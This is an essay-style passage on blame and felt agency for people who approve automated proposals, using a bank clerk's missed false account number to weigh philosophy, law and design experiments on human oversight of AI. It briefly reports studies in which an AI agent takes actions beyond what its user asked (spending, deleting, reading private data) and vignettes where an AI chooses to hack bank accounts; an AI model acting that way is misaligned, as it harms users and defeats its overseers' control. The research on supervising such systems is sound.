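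On this view, the feeling of agency could matter because it prompts people to check. Asha has that feeling, while Ben has to remind himself to check every transfer, all day. If that is harder, he had a slightly worse opportunity to check than she did, even though they had the same file, time and button.

Research on regret suggests how such a prompt might work. Frith (2013), in *Action, agency and responsibility*, reports that people bid higher in an auction when they expect to learn the winning bid, apparently to avoid the regret of losing narrowly. People also feel much less regret about an action that a majority of their group chose, even if they voted for it themselves, and less about a habitual action than a new one.

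When Ben confirms another transfer that the software has proposed, he is acting from habit and, in a sense, sharing the decision. He may therefore expect to feel little regret if the transfer goes wrong, and so have less reason to check it. This is a guess about approvers, because the studies were of other kinds of choice. They also don't show that weak felt agency reduces regret, since sharing a decision or acting from habit could reduce both agency and regret.

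Even if Ben lacks the prompt, opening the file may be only slightly harder for him. It takes 20 seconds, and the rule requiring it applies regardless of how he feels. On Nelkin's account, the reduction in blame should match the extra difficulty, so his blame would then be only slightly reduced.

Ben could also have compensated for his weak sense of agency. A driver who knows that motorways make them drowsy has a reason to plan a break. If Ben has noticed that confirming barely feels like his own action, he has a similar reason to put a note on his screen or check the files in a fixed order. His awareness could then count against him, because he knew of the risk and did nothing about it.

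The argument also depends on distinguishing what is hard for Ben from what he doesn't feel like doing. An experimenter could test which is affected by paying clerks a bonus for every false number they catch. If clerks with weak felt agency then catch as many as other clerks, and don't tire any faster, the weak feeling had probably made them less willing to check. If they still miss more, it has probably made false numbers harder to notice. Only the second result would clearly support reducing blame under a theory based on opportunity. None of the experiments on orders, shared tasks or machine advice made this comparison.

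### Whether the failure shows disregard

Other philosophers tie blame to a person's attitude towards the people their actions affect. P. F. Strawson argued in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that people resent an injury because of the ill will or indifference it shows. Treading on someone's hand by accident causes as much pain as doing it out of contempt, but it doesn't show that contempt. On this view, Ben would be to blame if confirming without checking showed too little concern for the café owner.

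Ben's weak sense of agency may seem to reduce his blame. Asha felt that she was sending a customer's money and still didn't look, which suggests that she cared more about saving 20 seconds than about the customer. Ben's failure is harder to interpret. He may care about customers but not have registered that one was affected, because all he saw was another row on a screen.

But failing to register something can show a lack of concern. In *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005), the philosopher Angela Smith discusses a person who forgets a close friend's birthday. The person didn't choose to forget and felt nothing at the time, yet the friend may reasonably be hurt, because people tend to remember what matters to them. Ben's numbness may likewise be a sign that customers don't matter much to him.

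The bank would need to know more about Ben to decide between these readings. It could look at whether he opened files when he recognised the customer's name, and whether he started checking after an earlier near miss. If he was careful with his mother's transfers, he could notice that a transfer affected someone, so his numbness towards other customers looks more like indifference.

If most conscientious clerks stop noticing the customers after a week with the same screen, Ben's failure to notice them reveals little about him in particular. That would weaken the case for resenting him, although he would still have broken a rule he knew.

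### Negligence without a feeling of fault

People commonly blame each other for negligence, even though negligent people often feel no fault at the time. Ben was aware of more than Sher's inattentive ferry pilot, because he knew he was confirming a transfer and that he hadn't opened the file. If the pilot can deserve blame, a reduced sense of agency is a weak defence for Ben.

Zimmerman, who traces all blame back to something the person knew was wrong, would ask how Ben came to stop opening files. If he decided one morning in March not to bother, although he knew the rule, he could deserve blame for that decision and what followed. If he drifted into the habit without noticing, Zimmerman's thesis might excuse him. But it would equally excuse Asha if she had drifted in the same way, even though she strongly felt that she was sending the money. The two sides disagree about how much a person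 must know to deserve blame, but neither bases its answer on how strongly the person feels that they performed the action.

Criminal law makes a similar distinction. Bonicalzi and Haggard explain that causing harm absent-mindedly may reduce the degree of mens rea, the guilty state of mind that many offences require, without making the action involuntary. They add that someone who serves a drink without knowing it is poisoned is likely to escape liability. Ben also did not know that the number was false, but unlike the person serving the drink, he had a duty to find out and an easy way to do so.

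### "It didn't feel like me"

People who face blame have a motive to say that an act did not feel like their own. By the time the bank asks Ben about the transfer, he knows the café has closed and his job is at risk. He may be lying, or he may sincerely remember the press as feeling less like his own act than it did at the time. A binding test given afterwards could not settle the question.

Some people would compare Ben to someone who followed orders. The experiments on orders found weaker binding and lower felt responsibility, and observers sometimes excuse people who follow instructions. Frith describes an experiment by Singer and colleagues in which participants could reward or punish the players of an investment game. Participants rewarded players who freely invested most of their stake and punished those who freely invested very little, but did neither to players who were following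 written instructions to invest those amounts.

The stakes in that game were small, and people dispute the excuse much more when an order leads to serious harm. Under the charter of the tribunal that tried Nazi leaders at Nuremberg, following a superior's orders did not free a defendant from responsibility, but the tribunal could consider it in reducing the punishment. Ben has a weaker claim to such a reduction, because nobody ordered him to release the money. The software proposed releasing it, and the bank employed him to refuse if the proposal was wrong.

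Ben might instead point to the research, but an average fall in clerks' felt agency would not show how far his own had fallen.

Group results are more useful for setting a standard. The English defence of loss of control, which can reduce murder to manslaughter, depends partly on how other people might have reacted. Bonicalzi and Haggard quote its requirement that a person of the defendant's age and sex, with normal tolerance and self-restraint, might have reacted in the same or a similar way in the circumstances. A bank could similarly ask whether a conscientious clerk working at Ben's screen would have missed the false number. If an experiment showed that most would, the bank would have good reason to doubt that Ben had a fair opportunity to catch it. This evidence would help Ben because it would show how hard the task was, regardless of what he felt.

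### What neuroscientists have claimed

Researchers who study felt agency often connect it with responsibility. Haggard and Tsakiris (2009) end a review of the experiments by discussing what the findings imply for notions of responsibility. In *Sense of agency in the human brain*, Haggard goes further and says that the sense of agency "underpins the concept of responsibility in human societies". After describing the flight-simulator experiment, *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* suggests that such findings might guide how people attribute responsibility when an automated system goes wrong.

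These claims could be about how the idea of responsibility arose or about how responsible a particular person is. Human societies might never have developed the idea if people had no experience of causing things, but it doesn't follow that each person's responsibility rises and falls with the strength of that experience. Similarly, a borrower who feels no obligation to repay a loan still owes the money, even if societies would never have developed the idea of debt without that feeling.

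Moretto, Walsh and Haggard (2011), in *Experience of agency and sense of responsibility*, directly tested the link between felt agency and responsibility. Participants performed simple actions in scenarios with unpredictable consequences that were either moral or economic. They perceived the effects as closer in time to their actions when the consequences were moral, and this binding was stronger for severely negative consequences than for moderately negative ones. Moretto and colleagues suggest that a tight link in time between action and effect may be a basic marker of the sense of responsibility.

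The experiment also shows why binding would be a poor guide to blame. Participants couldn't predict the consequence, so its severity can't have depended on how careful they were. If blame followed binding, two equally careless clerks would deserve different amounts of blame because one customer happened to lose more. Some philosophers accept that bad luck can increase blame, but they would need to argue for this without relying on time perception.

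The direction of the effect is uncertain too. Moretto and colleagues found stronger binding for worse outcomes, whereas Takahata and colleagues found weaker binding after a loss of money. Ben's binding might therefore be weak because he only confirmed the transfer, and the transfer's outcome might then strengthen it or weaken it further.

Frith links the feeling of responsibility to cooperation within a group. People who feel responsible can accept being held to account, and punishing those who exploit others helps keep a group cooperating. He does not claim the feeling is accurate. In his view, people learn it from their culture, and instructions can change it. He cites an experiment in which participants showed stronger binding between an involuntary key press and a tone when researchers encouraged them to see themselves as the tone's cause.

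If a few words from an experimenter can strengthen the sense of agency in someone who did nothing voluntary, a few words from a manager might weaken it in clerks who had full control. Telling bank staff that "the system handles everything" would not make them less blameworthy for skipping checks they knew they had to make. Frith's account also gives a practical reason to be wary of the excuse. If groups cooperate partly because their members feel responsible, they have an interest in not rewarding people for feeling less responsible. That reason concerns consequences, though, and doesn't settle what Ben deserves.

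Bonicalzi and Haggard think that felt control matters to the law and that neuroscience can help specify what should count as an excuse, but they find it problematic to let a weaker feeling of control reduce a person's accountability. As long as people can still stop themselves from breaking the law, they seem to have a duty to do so.

They add that people are often wrong about their own experience. For example, stimulating one part of the brain can make a person report a movement that never happened.

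The legal defences that Bonicalzi and Haggard review would not help Ben either. Automatism requires a loss of control over the body, and Ben controlled his finger. Insanity requires a "defect of reason" caused by a disease of the mind. Diminished responsibility and loss of control apply only to murder. In any case, a careless confirmation is more likely to lead to a disciplinary hearing, where the bank can set its own standards, than to a criminal trial. Bonicalzi and Haggard also cite the legal scholar Stephen Morse, who argues that neuroscience can describe an impairment but can't establish whether that impairment ought to excuse anyone in law. Similarly, a bank can't determine whether to excuse its clerks by measuring their sense of agency.

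### Whom observers blame

In several experiments, participants have divided responsibility between a person and an AI system. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, described a driver whose car had an AI warning system. The system was either active or inactive, and communicated by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants rated how far they agreed that the driver and the AI were each responsible, from −100 to 100.

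After a crash, participants rated the driver's blame 28 points lower when the AI was active than when it was inactive, and the AI's blame 47 points higher. The driver's rating was still 68 points above the AI's. When the driver avoided a crash, participants gave the active AI far more credit than the blame they had given it after a crash, and about as much credit as the driver. They gave these ratings even though they described the AI as a tool.

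Longin and colleagues then repeated the crash scenario with a warning system that did not use AI, and concluded that people don't share responsibility with an ordinary tool. Their results leave some doubt about this, because the driver's average rating still fell by 17 points when the tool was active. The fall was not significant in their statistical model, but their confidence interval for the average difference excludes zero. The follow-up also had only 194 participants, half as many as the AI version of the crash scenario. Part of the reduction in the driver's rating may come from having any help, with or without AI.

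The amount of blame also depends on who chose the wrongful act. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked participants to rate the blame of a person and an AI, each from 0 to 100, in short stories where both contributed to hacking bank accounts.

| Story | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person tells the AI to make money by hacking, and it does | 87 | 47 |
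| The person tells the AI to make money, and it chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI tells the person to make money by hacking, and the person does | 87 | 57 |
| The AI tells the person to make money, and the person chooses to hack | 94 | 26 |

The person who hacks accounts because an AI said so most resembles an approver, since the machine chose the act and the person carried it out. Participants blamed that person as much as the one who thought of the crime and had the AI carry it out. But they were judging someone who knowingly committed a crime, whereas Ben did not know that the number was false. None of the four stories describes a person who approves an action that later turns out to be harmful.

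Carro and Lagnado describe their work as an explanation of how people judge, not a guide to how they ought to judge. A driver with a working warning system has a better chance of avoiding a crash than one without, which could be a reason to blame that driver more after a crash. In the driving results, however, participants assigned that driver less responsibility. They may have had a good reason, such as thinking that the system should have done more, but the ratings alone can't show that the reason was good.

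Judgements also vary with the person making them. Spaccasassi, Cenka and colleagues measured the sense of agency of 70 people in an online pilot experiment, then showed them short clips of one person hurting another (*Sense of agency predicts severity of moral judgments*). Those with a stronger sense of agency over their own actions judged accidental harm more strictly. If the result holds up in larger studies, one manager might judge Ben more harshly than another because the first has a stronger sense of agency, though that difference between the managers can't change what he deserves.

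Blame also depends on culture. Frith reports that the Mopan Maya of Central America punish accidental and deliberate harm equally. Such a group would give little weight to Ben's weak feeling of agency or Carla's lack of control.

The crash and hacking experiments also don't vary how the driver or user felt. In a more relevant experiment, researchers would describe Asha to some participants and Ben to others, changing only the feeling of agency. This would show whether participants accept a weak feeling of agency as an excuse. They might excuse Ben because they assume he had less control, so the researchers would also have to ask how easily participants think he could have stopped the transfer.

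### Those who design the approval step

The clerks did not choose their screens, their workload or the time it takes to open a file. If the bank could foresee that its arrangement would make clerks less careful, it may deserve some or all of the blame for what happened to the café.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish analysed several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage that followed. She argues that people may wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over how the system behaved. She calls this a moral crumple zone, after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, whether accidentally or intentionally.

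Carla and Dev fit this description. The bank gave them the power to reject any transfer but only enough time to check one in ten. If it then announces that "a member of staff approved the payment", it is using them to protect its system. Ben fits less well, because he had the time and the means to check. Elish's argument concerns people who lacked control, and it would be a mistake to extend it to everyone who felt they lacked it.

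It isn't always obvious which kind of approver someone is. Christen, Burri and colleagues (2023), in *Who is controlling whom?*, warn that people who supervise AI risk becoming "moral scapegoats". In their example, an AI proposes to bring down a terrorist's drone over a park, where few people are likely to be. The supervisor wants to decide quickly and lets the choice stand without checking who is there. A kindergarten is holding its garden party there, and many children die.

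Christen and colleagues say that the supervisor could hardly have second-guessed the AI. But they also imagine a version in which the decision starts with the human, and there the operator does check who is in the park. The supervisor's case resembles Ben's if there were a few seconds to look, and Dev's if looking would have let the drone reach its target.

Having a veto may also give people less control than designers assume. In a laboratory experiment described by Christen and colleagues, participants watched the start of simulated moon landings and predicted whether each would succeed. They correctly predicted 68% of landings by a human expert and 58% of landings by an AI, and did not realise that the AI was harder to predict. A "Reject" button is of little use to supervisors who can't tell when a machine is about to fail, and they may not know that they can't tell.

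Some people would divide a fixed amount of blame between the bank and the clerk, and observers seem to do something similar. In another of their experiments, Carro and Lagnado added the company that had developed the AI. In one story, the company knew from testing that the system could attack banks and released it anyway. In the other, it skipped the tests. Although participants rated each party on a separate scale, they gave the user lower ratings than in the stories without a developer, especially when the user had asked only for money. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed. The user who asked only for money had also left the AI unsupervised, which one might expect to increase blame.

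But a second wrongdoer does not by itself make the first less guilty. If two people each forget to lock a different door, and either lock would have stopped a burglar, each has still made a mistake. The bank's failings reduce the blame Ben deserves only if they changed what he could reasonably know or do. A misleading message such as "Account number verified" would have changed that a great deal. A screen that made confirming feel like turning a page would have changed it only to the extent that it made checking harder.

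The bank could deserve blame without Ben deserving any less. How much blame it deserves depends on what it could have foreseen and how easily it could have acted. It could have foreseen missed errors by testing its clerks with a few harmless false numbers, even though researchers haven't established that weak felt agency makes people careless.

In Carla's and Dev's cases, most or all of the blame moves to the bank, because it asked for checks that it left no time to make. Ben and the bank share the blame if the bank knew from such a test that clerks at his screen were missing false numbers and didn't change it. Ben still knew the rule and skipped a 20-second check. The blame stays mainly with him if the bank had shown him his own test results, reminded him to open the files and given him time to do it. If the bank dismisses Ben but changes nothing else, it will have less of an excuse when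 the next clerk confirms a false number at the same screen.

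## Whether approval can be designed to restore authorship

A bank that wants to keep the next clerk from missing a false number can change the screen. Some changes might make clerks feel more strongly that they are making the payments they confirm, and some might help them catch wrong proposals, but a change can do one without the other. Most researchers who have tried to restore felt agency have examined only whether the feeling returns, not whether people catch more errors.

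### Showing what the machine intends and how sure it is

One approach is to tell people more about the machine. Le Goff, Rey and colleagues tested the kind of message that Pagliari and her co-authors recommend, which tells operators what a system is about to do next (*Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*). Vantrepotte and colleagues instead displayed the machine's confidence, its estimate of how likely it was to be right (*Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions*, 2022).

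Participants had to avoid an obstacle by going left or right. On some trials they chose the direction, and on others they had to take the direction the machine had chosen. They saw the machine's confidence on some trials but not on others.

Participants had a stronger sense of agency when they could see the machine's confidence. Their sense of agency was also stronger when the machine chose for them, the opposite of the flight simulator result. The researchers attribute this to the lighter mental load of not having to decide. Participants also performed better and were more confident in the decision in both conditions. But they could not refuse an imposed direction, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have caught the machine's mistakes.

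In a follow-up study, *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023) used three machines. On average, one was right less often than the participants, one about as often and one more often. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots and pressed an arrow key to avoid it, then estimated the delay before a sound. The analysis covered 34 people, who each completed 432 trials.

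When participants chose for themselves, they were right 82.2% of the time if they could see the machine's confidence in each direction and 78.8% if they couldn't. The improvement was statistically significant only with the most reliable machine, so participants may simply have followed good advice.

Showing the machine's confidence made no significant overall difference to binding. When the confidence was hidden, binding was stronger if the machine chose (156 ms) than if the participant did (121 ms), but this difference was not significant when the confidence was shown. Binding was strongest, at 184 ms, when the least reliable machine displayed its confidence. Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest that people put more mental effort into working with a poor machine and that binding increases with this effort. That fits poorly with Zanatto's experiments, in which extra mental work weakened binding.

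The follow-up also comes slightly closer to measuring whether people notice errors. After each imposed choice, participants rated their agreement with it from 1 to 8 before learning whether it was right. Their average agreement was 4.9 with the least reliable machine, 5.7 with the middle one and 6.3 with the most reliable. On hard trials, participants who could see the machine's confidence distinguished between all three machines, while those who could not see it distinguished only the worst from the best. Displaying confidence may therefore help people decide which system to doubt. However, participants still had to press the key the machine selected, and people who doubt a system overall could miss a particular mistake.

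These researchers also count it as a success when people find a system more acceptable, but that can be a bad sign when those people have to approve the system's actions. Participants were more satisfied with the least reliable machine when it displayed its confidence, although the display did not significantly improve their choices with it. A clerk who becomes more satisfied with unreliable payment software may reject fewer of its mistakes.

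The machines' confidence in this experiment also matched their reliability and the difficulty of each trial. Payment software that reads a forged invoice could assign 99% confidence to the account number because it has read the number correctly. Displaying that confidence score would make the clerk less likely to open the supplier's record.

### Keeping people's hands on the controls

Another approach is to leave people some of the physical work. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada studied how much a machine can take over before people notice they have lost control.

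The two experiments each had 30 participants, who used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a white bar that moved unpredictably across a screen. The computer secretly corrected the cursor's position. At 33% automation, for example, it removed a third of the distance between the cursor and the centre of the bar. At full automation, the cursor followed the centre perfectly, however the participant moved the joystick. Participants had to keep moving the joystick, because the cursor disappeared if they stopped for more than a second. After each trial of about 17 seconds, they rated from 1 to 7 how much control they had felt and how well they had performed.

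| Automation | Felt control, compared with no automation | Rated performance, compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | Higher | Higher |
| 66% | No significant difference | Higher |
| 80%, 85% and 90% | No significant difference | Higher |
| 95% | Lower | Higher |
| Full | Lower | Higher |

Participants reported about as much control as usual even when the computer removed 90% of their error. Ueda and colleagues conclude that a small contribution may be enough to maintain the sense of agency, but they don't know whether the 90% limit applies to other tasks.

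*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* cites an experiment in which computer assistance increased people's sense of agency even though they knew they were being helped. This is evidence against the objection that participants felt in control only because nobody had told them about the corrections.

More seriously for approvers, the computer never made a mistake in the assisted trials of these experiments, so participants had no errors to catch and would have performed better by leaving everything to it. Their sense of agency at 90% automation was also partly an illusion, because they took credit for accuracy that came from the computer.

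Evidence from driving suggests that physical involvement is not enough to prevent errors. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes a study in which a car's monitoring system got drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, but they still failed to stop the car from hitting an object. The review concludes that drivers' mental engagement matters most.

A payment clerk approves with one press rather than a continuous movement, so the nearest equivalent would be to have the clerk type the amount and account number that the software has found. The flight simulator evidence suggests this would preserve some felt agency. But copying a false number from the screen does not correct it, so the extra work would help only if it led the clerk to check the number against another source.

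### A flash that feels like control

Nakashima and Kumada's *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* shows most clearly that an interface can raise felt agency without giving people any control. Participants watched a black circle move across a screen and pressed a key to brake it near a goal. They knew that the computer would stop the circle on some trials regardless of when they pressed, and it did so on 90 of the 105 trials in each block. After every trial, they rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they felt that they had stopped the circle themselves.

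On half of the automatic trials in one block, the circle flashed white when participants pressed the key. The 24 participants' ratings averaged 6.08 with the flash and 5.82 without it. Ratings averaged 6.80 on the trials that participants controlled, so the flash closed about a quarter of the gap between automatic and controlled trials.

The circle never flashed on trials that participants controlled, so a flash at the key press meant that the press had not stopped the circle. The flash still made participants feel more strongly that their press had stopped it.

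Attention alone can't explain the effect. When the circle flashed at random moments unrelated to the key press, ratings fell from 5.91 to 5.54. In a second experiment, flashing the circle again raised ratings, from 5.07 to 5.51, while a white square that appeared above the circle made no significant difference. In a third, participants knew they controlled every trial, and the flash had no effect. The flash seems to raise ratings when people know that a machine may be in control, as approvers always do.

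The effect is small, and some of it may come from how people use rating scales. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* warns that people who notice several conditions tend to rate each one differently, even if they feel the same in all of them. That tendency would not explain why a flash at the press raised ratings and a random flash lowered them.

Nakashima and Kumada also found that participants who lost the most felt agency on automatic trials gained the most from the flash (r = 0.43). They suggest that such responses might help people who feel least involved. However, they calculated both the loss and the gain from each participant's average rating on automatic trials without a flash. An average that was low by chance would inflate both, so at least part of the correlation could be an artefact.

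The two researchers warn that a sense of agency without actual control could lead to careless behaviour and accidents, and that designers who produce it may be deceiving operators. Their experiments could not test whether the flash made people more careful, because it came after the press.

The illusion could also affect how approvers see their own guilt. Suppose a weapon operator presses a button whenever a light comes on, and the manufacturer replaces the button with a heavy trigger that vibrates and adds a screen that flashes at each press. The operator still knows nothing about the target. If the weapon kills the wrong person, the operator may now feel that they caused the death and accept blame for a mistake that no operator in their position could have recognised. Investigators may take the admission as evidence of fault. The manufacturer, which deserves more of the blame, would benefit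 from a feeling that its design created.

This is a conjecture, because Nakashima and Kumada asked about control, not blame. But *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes illusions of control as common when people work with automated systems, so a designer could create such an illusion unintentionally.

A designer can check for this hazard by asking whether a different decision by the approver would have changed the display. From a message that reads "You stopped this payment", the clerk learns that rejecting the payment had a real effect. A button that lights up the same way whatever the clerk does, and whether or not the press changes anything, only strengthens the clerk's sense of agency.

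### Making people think before they approve

Other remedies change what approvers have to do. Didion and colleagues call for interfaces that prompt reflection, and designers have tested several, called cognitive forcing functions. These make people stop and think before they can continue, for instance by having them commit to an answer before they see the machine's. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. In medicine, a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first.

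Researchers in this field usually measure mistakes, so their results are relevant to the second question. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people followed wrong suggestions less often when they had to consider why the machine might be wrong than when they only read its explanations. People often found the most effective interventions frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

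Forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that people rely on machines less uncritically in one-off decisions when they must commit to a judgement first, and that this works more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites an experiment in which 373 participants assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, and an organisation can't assume that its approvers enjoy it.

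Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing on plans, which are closer to the proposals approvers see. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, an AI had produced a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted mistake (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft.

Participants first rated how ready the plan and draft were. They then answered one of three sets of questions, or none:

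- which assumptions lay behind each step of the plan
- how the result would change if a key step were different
- both of these, one after the other.

Afterwards, participants rated the plan and draft again and wrote feedback to the AI system. Ghosh and colleagues counted them as relying too much on the AI if, in that feedback, they accepted work that contained a planted mistake.

The questions about assumptions reduced this overreliance most, without increasing mental workload. Participants who answered them were also more likely to change their first rating than those who answered no questions, although the effect was small (Cramér's V = 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1). Combining the two kinds of question appeared ineffective or even harmful.

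Participants nevertheless thought the what-if questions were more helpful. An organisation that asked its approvers which kind to use would probably pick the less effective one. The result also suggests that a pause alone is not enough, since both kinds of question interrupted people, but only the questions about assumptions made them significantly more likely to revise their ratings than no questions did.

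The participants were reviewing drafts that they could send back, not authorising actions with immediate effects. Ghosh and colleagues also did not set out to measure felt agency, so a reduction in overreliance doesn't show that anyone felt more like an author. They cite research by Swaroop and colleagues, who identified a group of "over-reliers" who put in less effort with AI support and felt less agency and choice. This association is consistent with weak felt agency making people careless, but people may also feel less agency because they have stopped trying.

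Displaying an agent's assumptions may not have the same effect as asking about them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a test in which people looked for errors in the work of an AI agent that operated a computer. With a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and became more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. This is a drawback for approvers, because the added confidence gives them less reason to look again.

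The effort a check takes also seems to matter. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the machine's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A clerk might similarly ignore a long explanation of how the software read an invoice but notice two account numbers printed side by side.

### Setting rules in advance

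People can also decide before they see a proposal by writing a general rule. This gives them a kind of authorship, because the machine then applies their policy. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether writing such rules also protects people.

The 113 participants, none of whom had a professional software background, supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or blocked every action, and a second relied on a model that reviewed actions automatically. The third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

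Participants who wrote rules blocked a smaller share of the unrequested actions than those who decided on each action individually, by 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rule writers let through 148 of these actions, about 60%. Only 15 of the 148 ran automatically under an "allow" rule, and participants had looked at and approved the other 133.

This happened because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which returned most decisions to them during the day. They saw fewer prompts than the group that approved everything (an average of 10.9, compared with 18), but writing the rules took up much of the time this saved, and their total time was not reliably lower.

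The result counts against the simple idea that people enforce a limit more carefully if they set it themselves, but doesn't refute it, because an "ask" rule only postpones the decision. Yan also compared the three designs as wholes, so it is unclear which feature made people approve more. Perhaps participants took a prompt as a sign that their rule was already protecting them. A clerk who had written the rule "ask me about payments over £10,000" might likewise feel reassured when asked about the £18,400 payment, and release it.

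### Choosing, giving reasons and waiting

The experiment on the number of alternatives and the ghost game suggest that letting approvers choose between several prepared actions should raise their ratings of agency. It is doubtful that choosing would also strengthen binding. People who made the choice did not show stronger binding in the ghost game or in the experiments on commanders and intermediaries, and Vantrepotte's participants showed weaker binding when they chose without seeing the machine's confidence.

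Choosing between options helps people catch errors only if the options differ in what might be wrong. If every option contains the same mistake, the approver can choose freely and thoughtfully and still approve the mistake.

Having to give a reason might work like the questions about assumptions, or like the prospect of an audit. The effect would depend largely on how the reason is given. A clerk who must write "account number matches the supplier's record" has to look at the record or lie, but one who picks "routine payment" from a menu can do so without either, and will soon pick it automatically.

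A deliberate delay is the easiest remedy to add but has the weakest support. People missed more errors when experimenters gave them less time, but a clerk who must wait for a button to become active may spend the time reading email. A five-second wait on each of 300 daily payments also takes 25 minutes a day.

The timing of a delay also affects how much control people feel. In the third experiment by Nakashima and Kumada, participants' average rating of control fell from about 6.4 to 4.1 when the delay between pressing the key and braking the circle grew from 100 to 500 ms. A wait before the press should not have this effect. A wait after it, such as a minute in which the clerk can recall the payment, might weaken the clerk's sense of agency while giving them a chance to correct a mistake. The company should still prefer the later wait, because being able to recall a payment is more important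 than feeling responsible for it.

These interruptions can irritate people enough to defeat their purpose. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports interviews with eight people who used AI agents. One said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself." But confirming only at the end was unsatisfying too. Six said they were unsure when to check, even though they could take over at any moment. The paper proposes scheduling confirmations according to how accurate the agent is and how long it takes to find a mistake, correct it and redo the work.

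### Three versions of a payment screen

Suppose a company's clerk released £18,400 to a fraudster, and the company wants to redesign the screen the clerk used. The payment went to a false account number from the invoice, although the correct one was in the supplier's record.

In the first version, the clerk sees the filled-in payment and one button, "Release". In the second, the software prepares two payments, one for today and one for the due date, and the clerk picks one. In the third, the clerk sees the supplier's record and the purchase order, and enters the amount and the last four digits of the account to pay. The software's proposal appears only after that, with any difference from the clerk's entries in red.

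| Screen | Does it raise felt agency? | Does it help the clerk catch the false number? |
|---|---|---|
| One button | No. Confirming without a choice gave weaker binding and lower ratings in the flight simulator. | Nothing suggests that it would. |
| Two prepared options | Ratings would probably rise. Binding might not. | Probably not, because both payments go to the same account. |
| The clerk decides first | Probably, because the clerk selects the payment. Nobody has tested it on a screen like this. | Forcing experiments suggest that it might, but some interventions failed. |

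The one-button screen could become safer without making the clerk feel any more like an author. If it showed the invoice's account number next to the one in the record, checking would take a second or two. In the experiments on explanations, people used information when it made checking easier than doing the task alone, which supports this change.

The screen with two options has the same risk as the flash. A clerk who chooses the date may feel that they decided the whole payment, including the account number, which they had no reason to think about. If the company instead offered a choice between the account on the invoice and the account in the record, the clerk would probably catch the fraud, but perhaps only because both numbers were visible. To find out whether choosing itself helps, the company would have to compare this screen with a one-button screen that shows both numbers.

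The third version has the strongest case for catching errors, but most of the evidence comes from other tasks. In the experiments where people committed to a judgement first, the decisions were one-off, whereas the clerk would do this 300 times a day. After a month, the clerk might enter the digits without thinking. The screen must also take the clerk to the supplier's record. If the clerk worked from the invoice, they would enter the false number, it would match the software's number, and both would look right.

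At 20 seconds a payment, entering an answer first would take 100 minutes a day. It would also give the company a record of what the clerk would have done without the software. If the clerk's first answers were never better than the software's proposals, approval would add little.

The company could compare the three screens by testing clerks with the same harmless false numbers on each, and separately asking them how much the decisions felt like their own. It should run the test for several months, since a screen that works in the first week may stop working once clerks are used to it.

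The company may not need the clerk to stop this fraud. Software that holds both account numbers can compare them and stop every payment where they differ. The third version is worth the clerk's time when the software has nothing to compare, such as when a supplier is new or says it has changed banks. The clerk would then phone the supplier, on a number from the signed contract, before seeing the proposed payment. If 12 of the 300 payments were of this kind and each call took five minutes, the calls would take an hour a day. The clerk would also have good reason to feel that those 12 decisions were their own, because each would depend on information that only the clerk had obtained.
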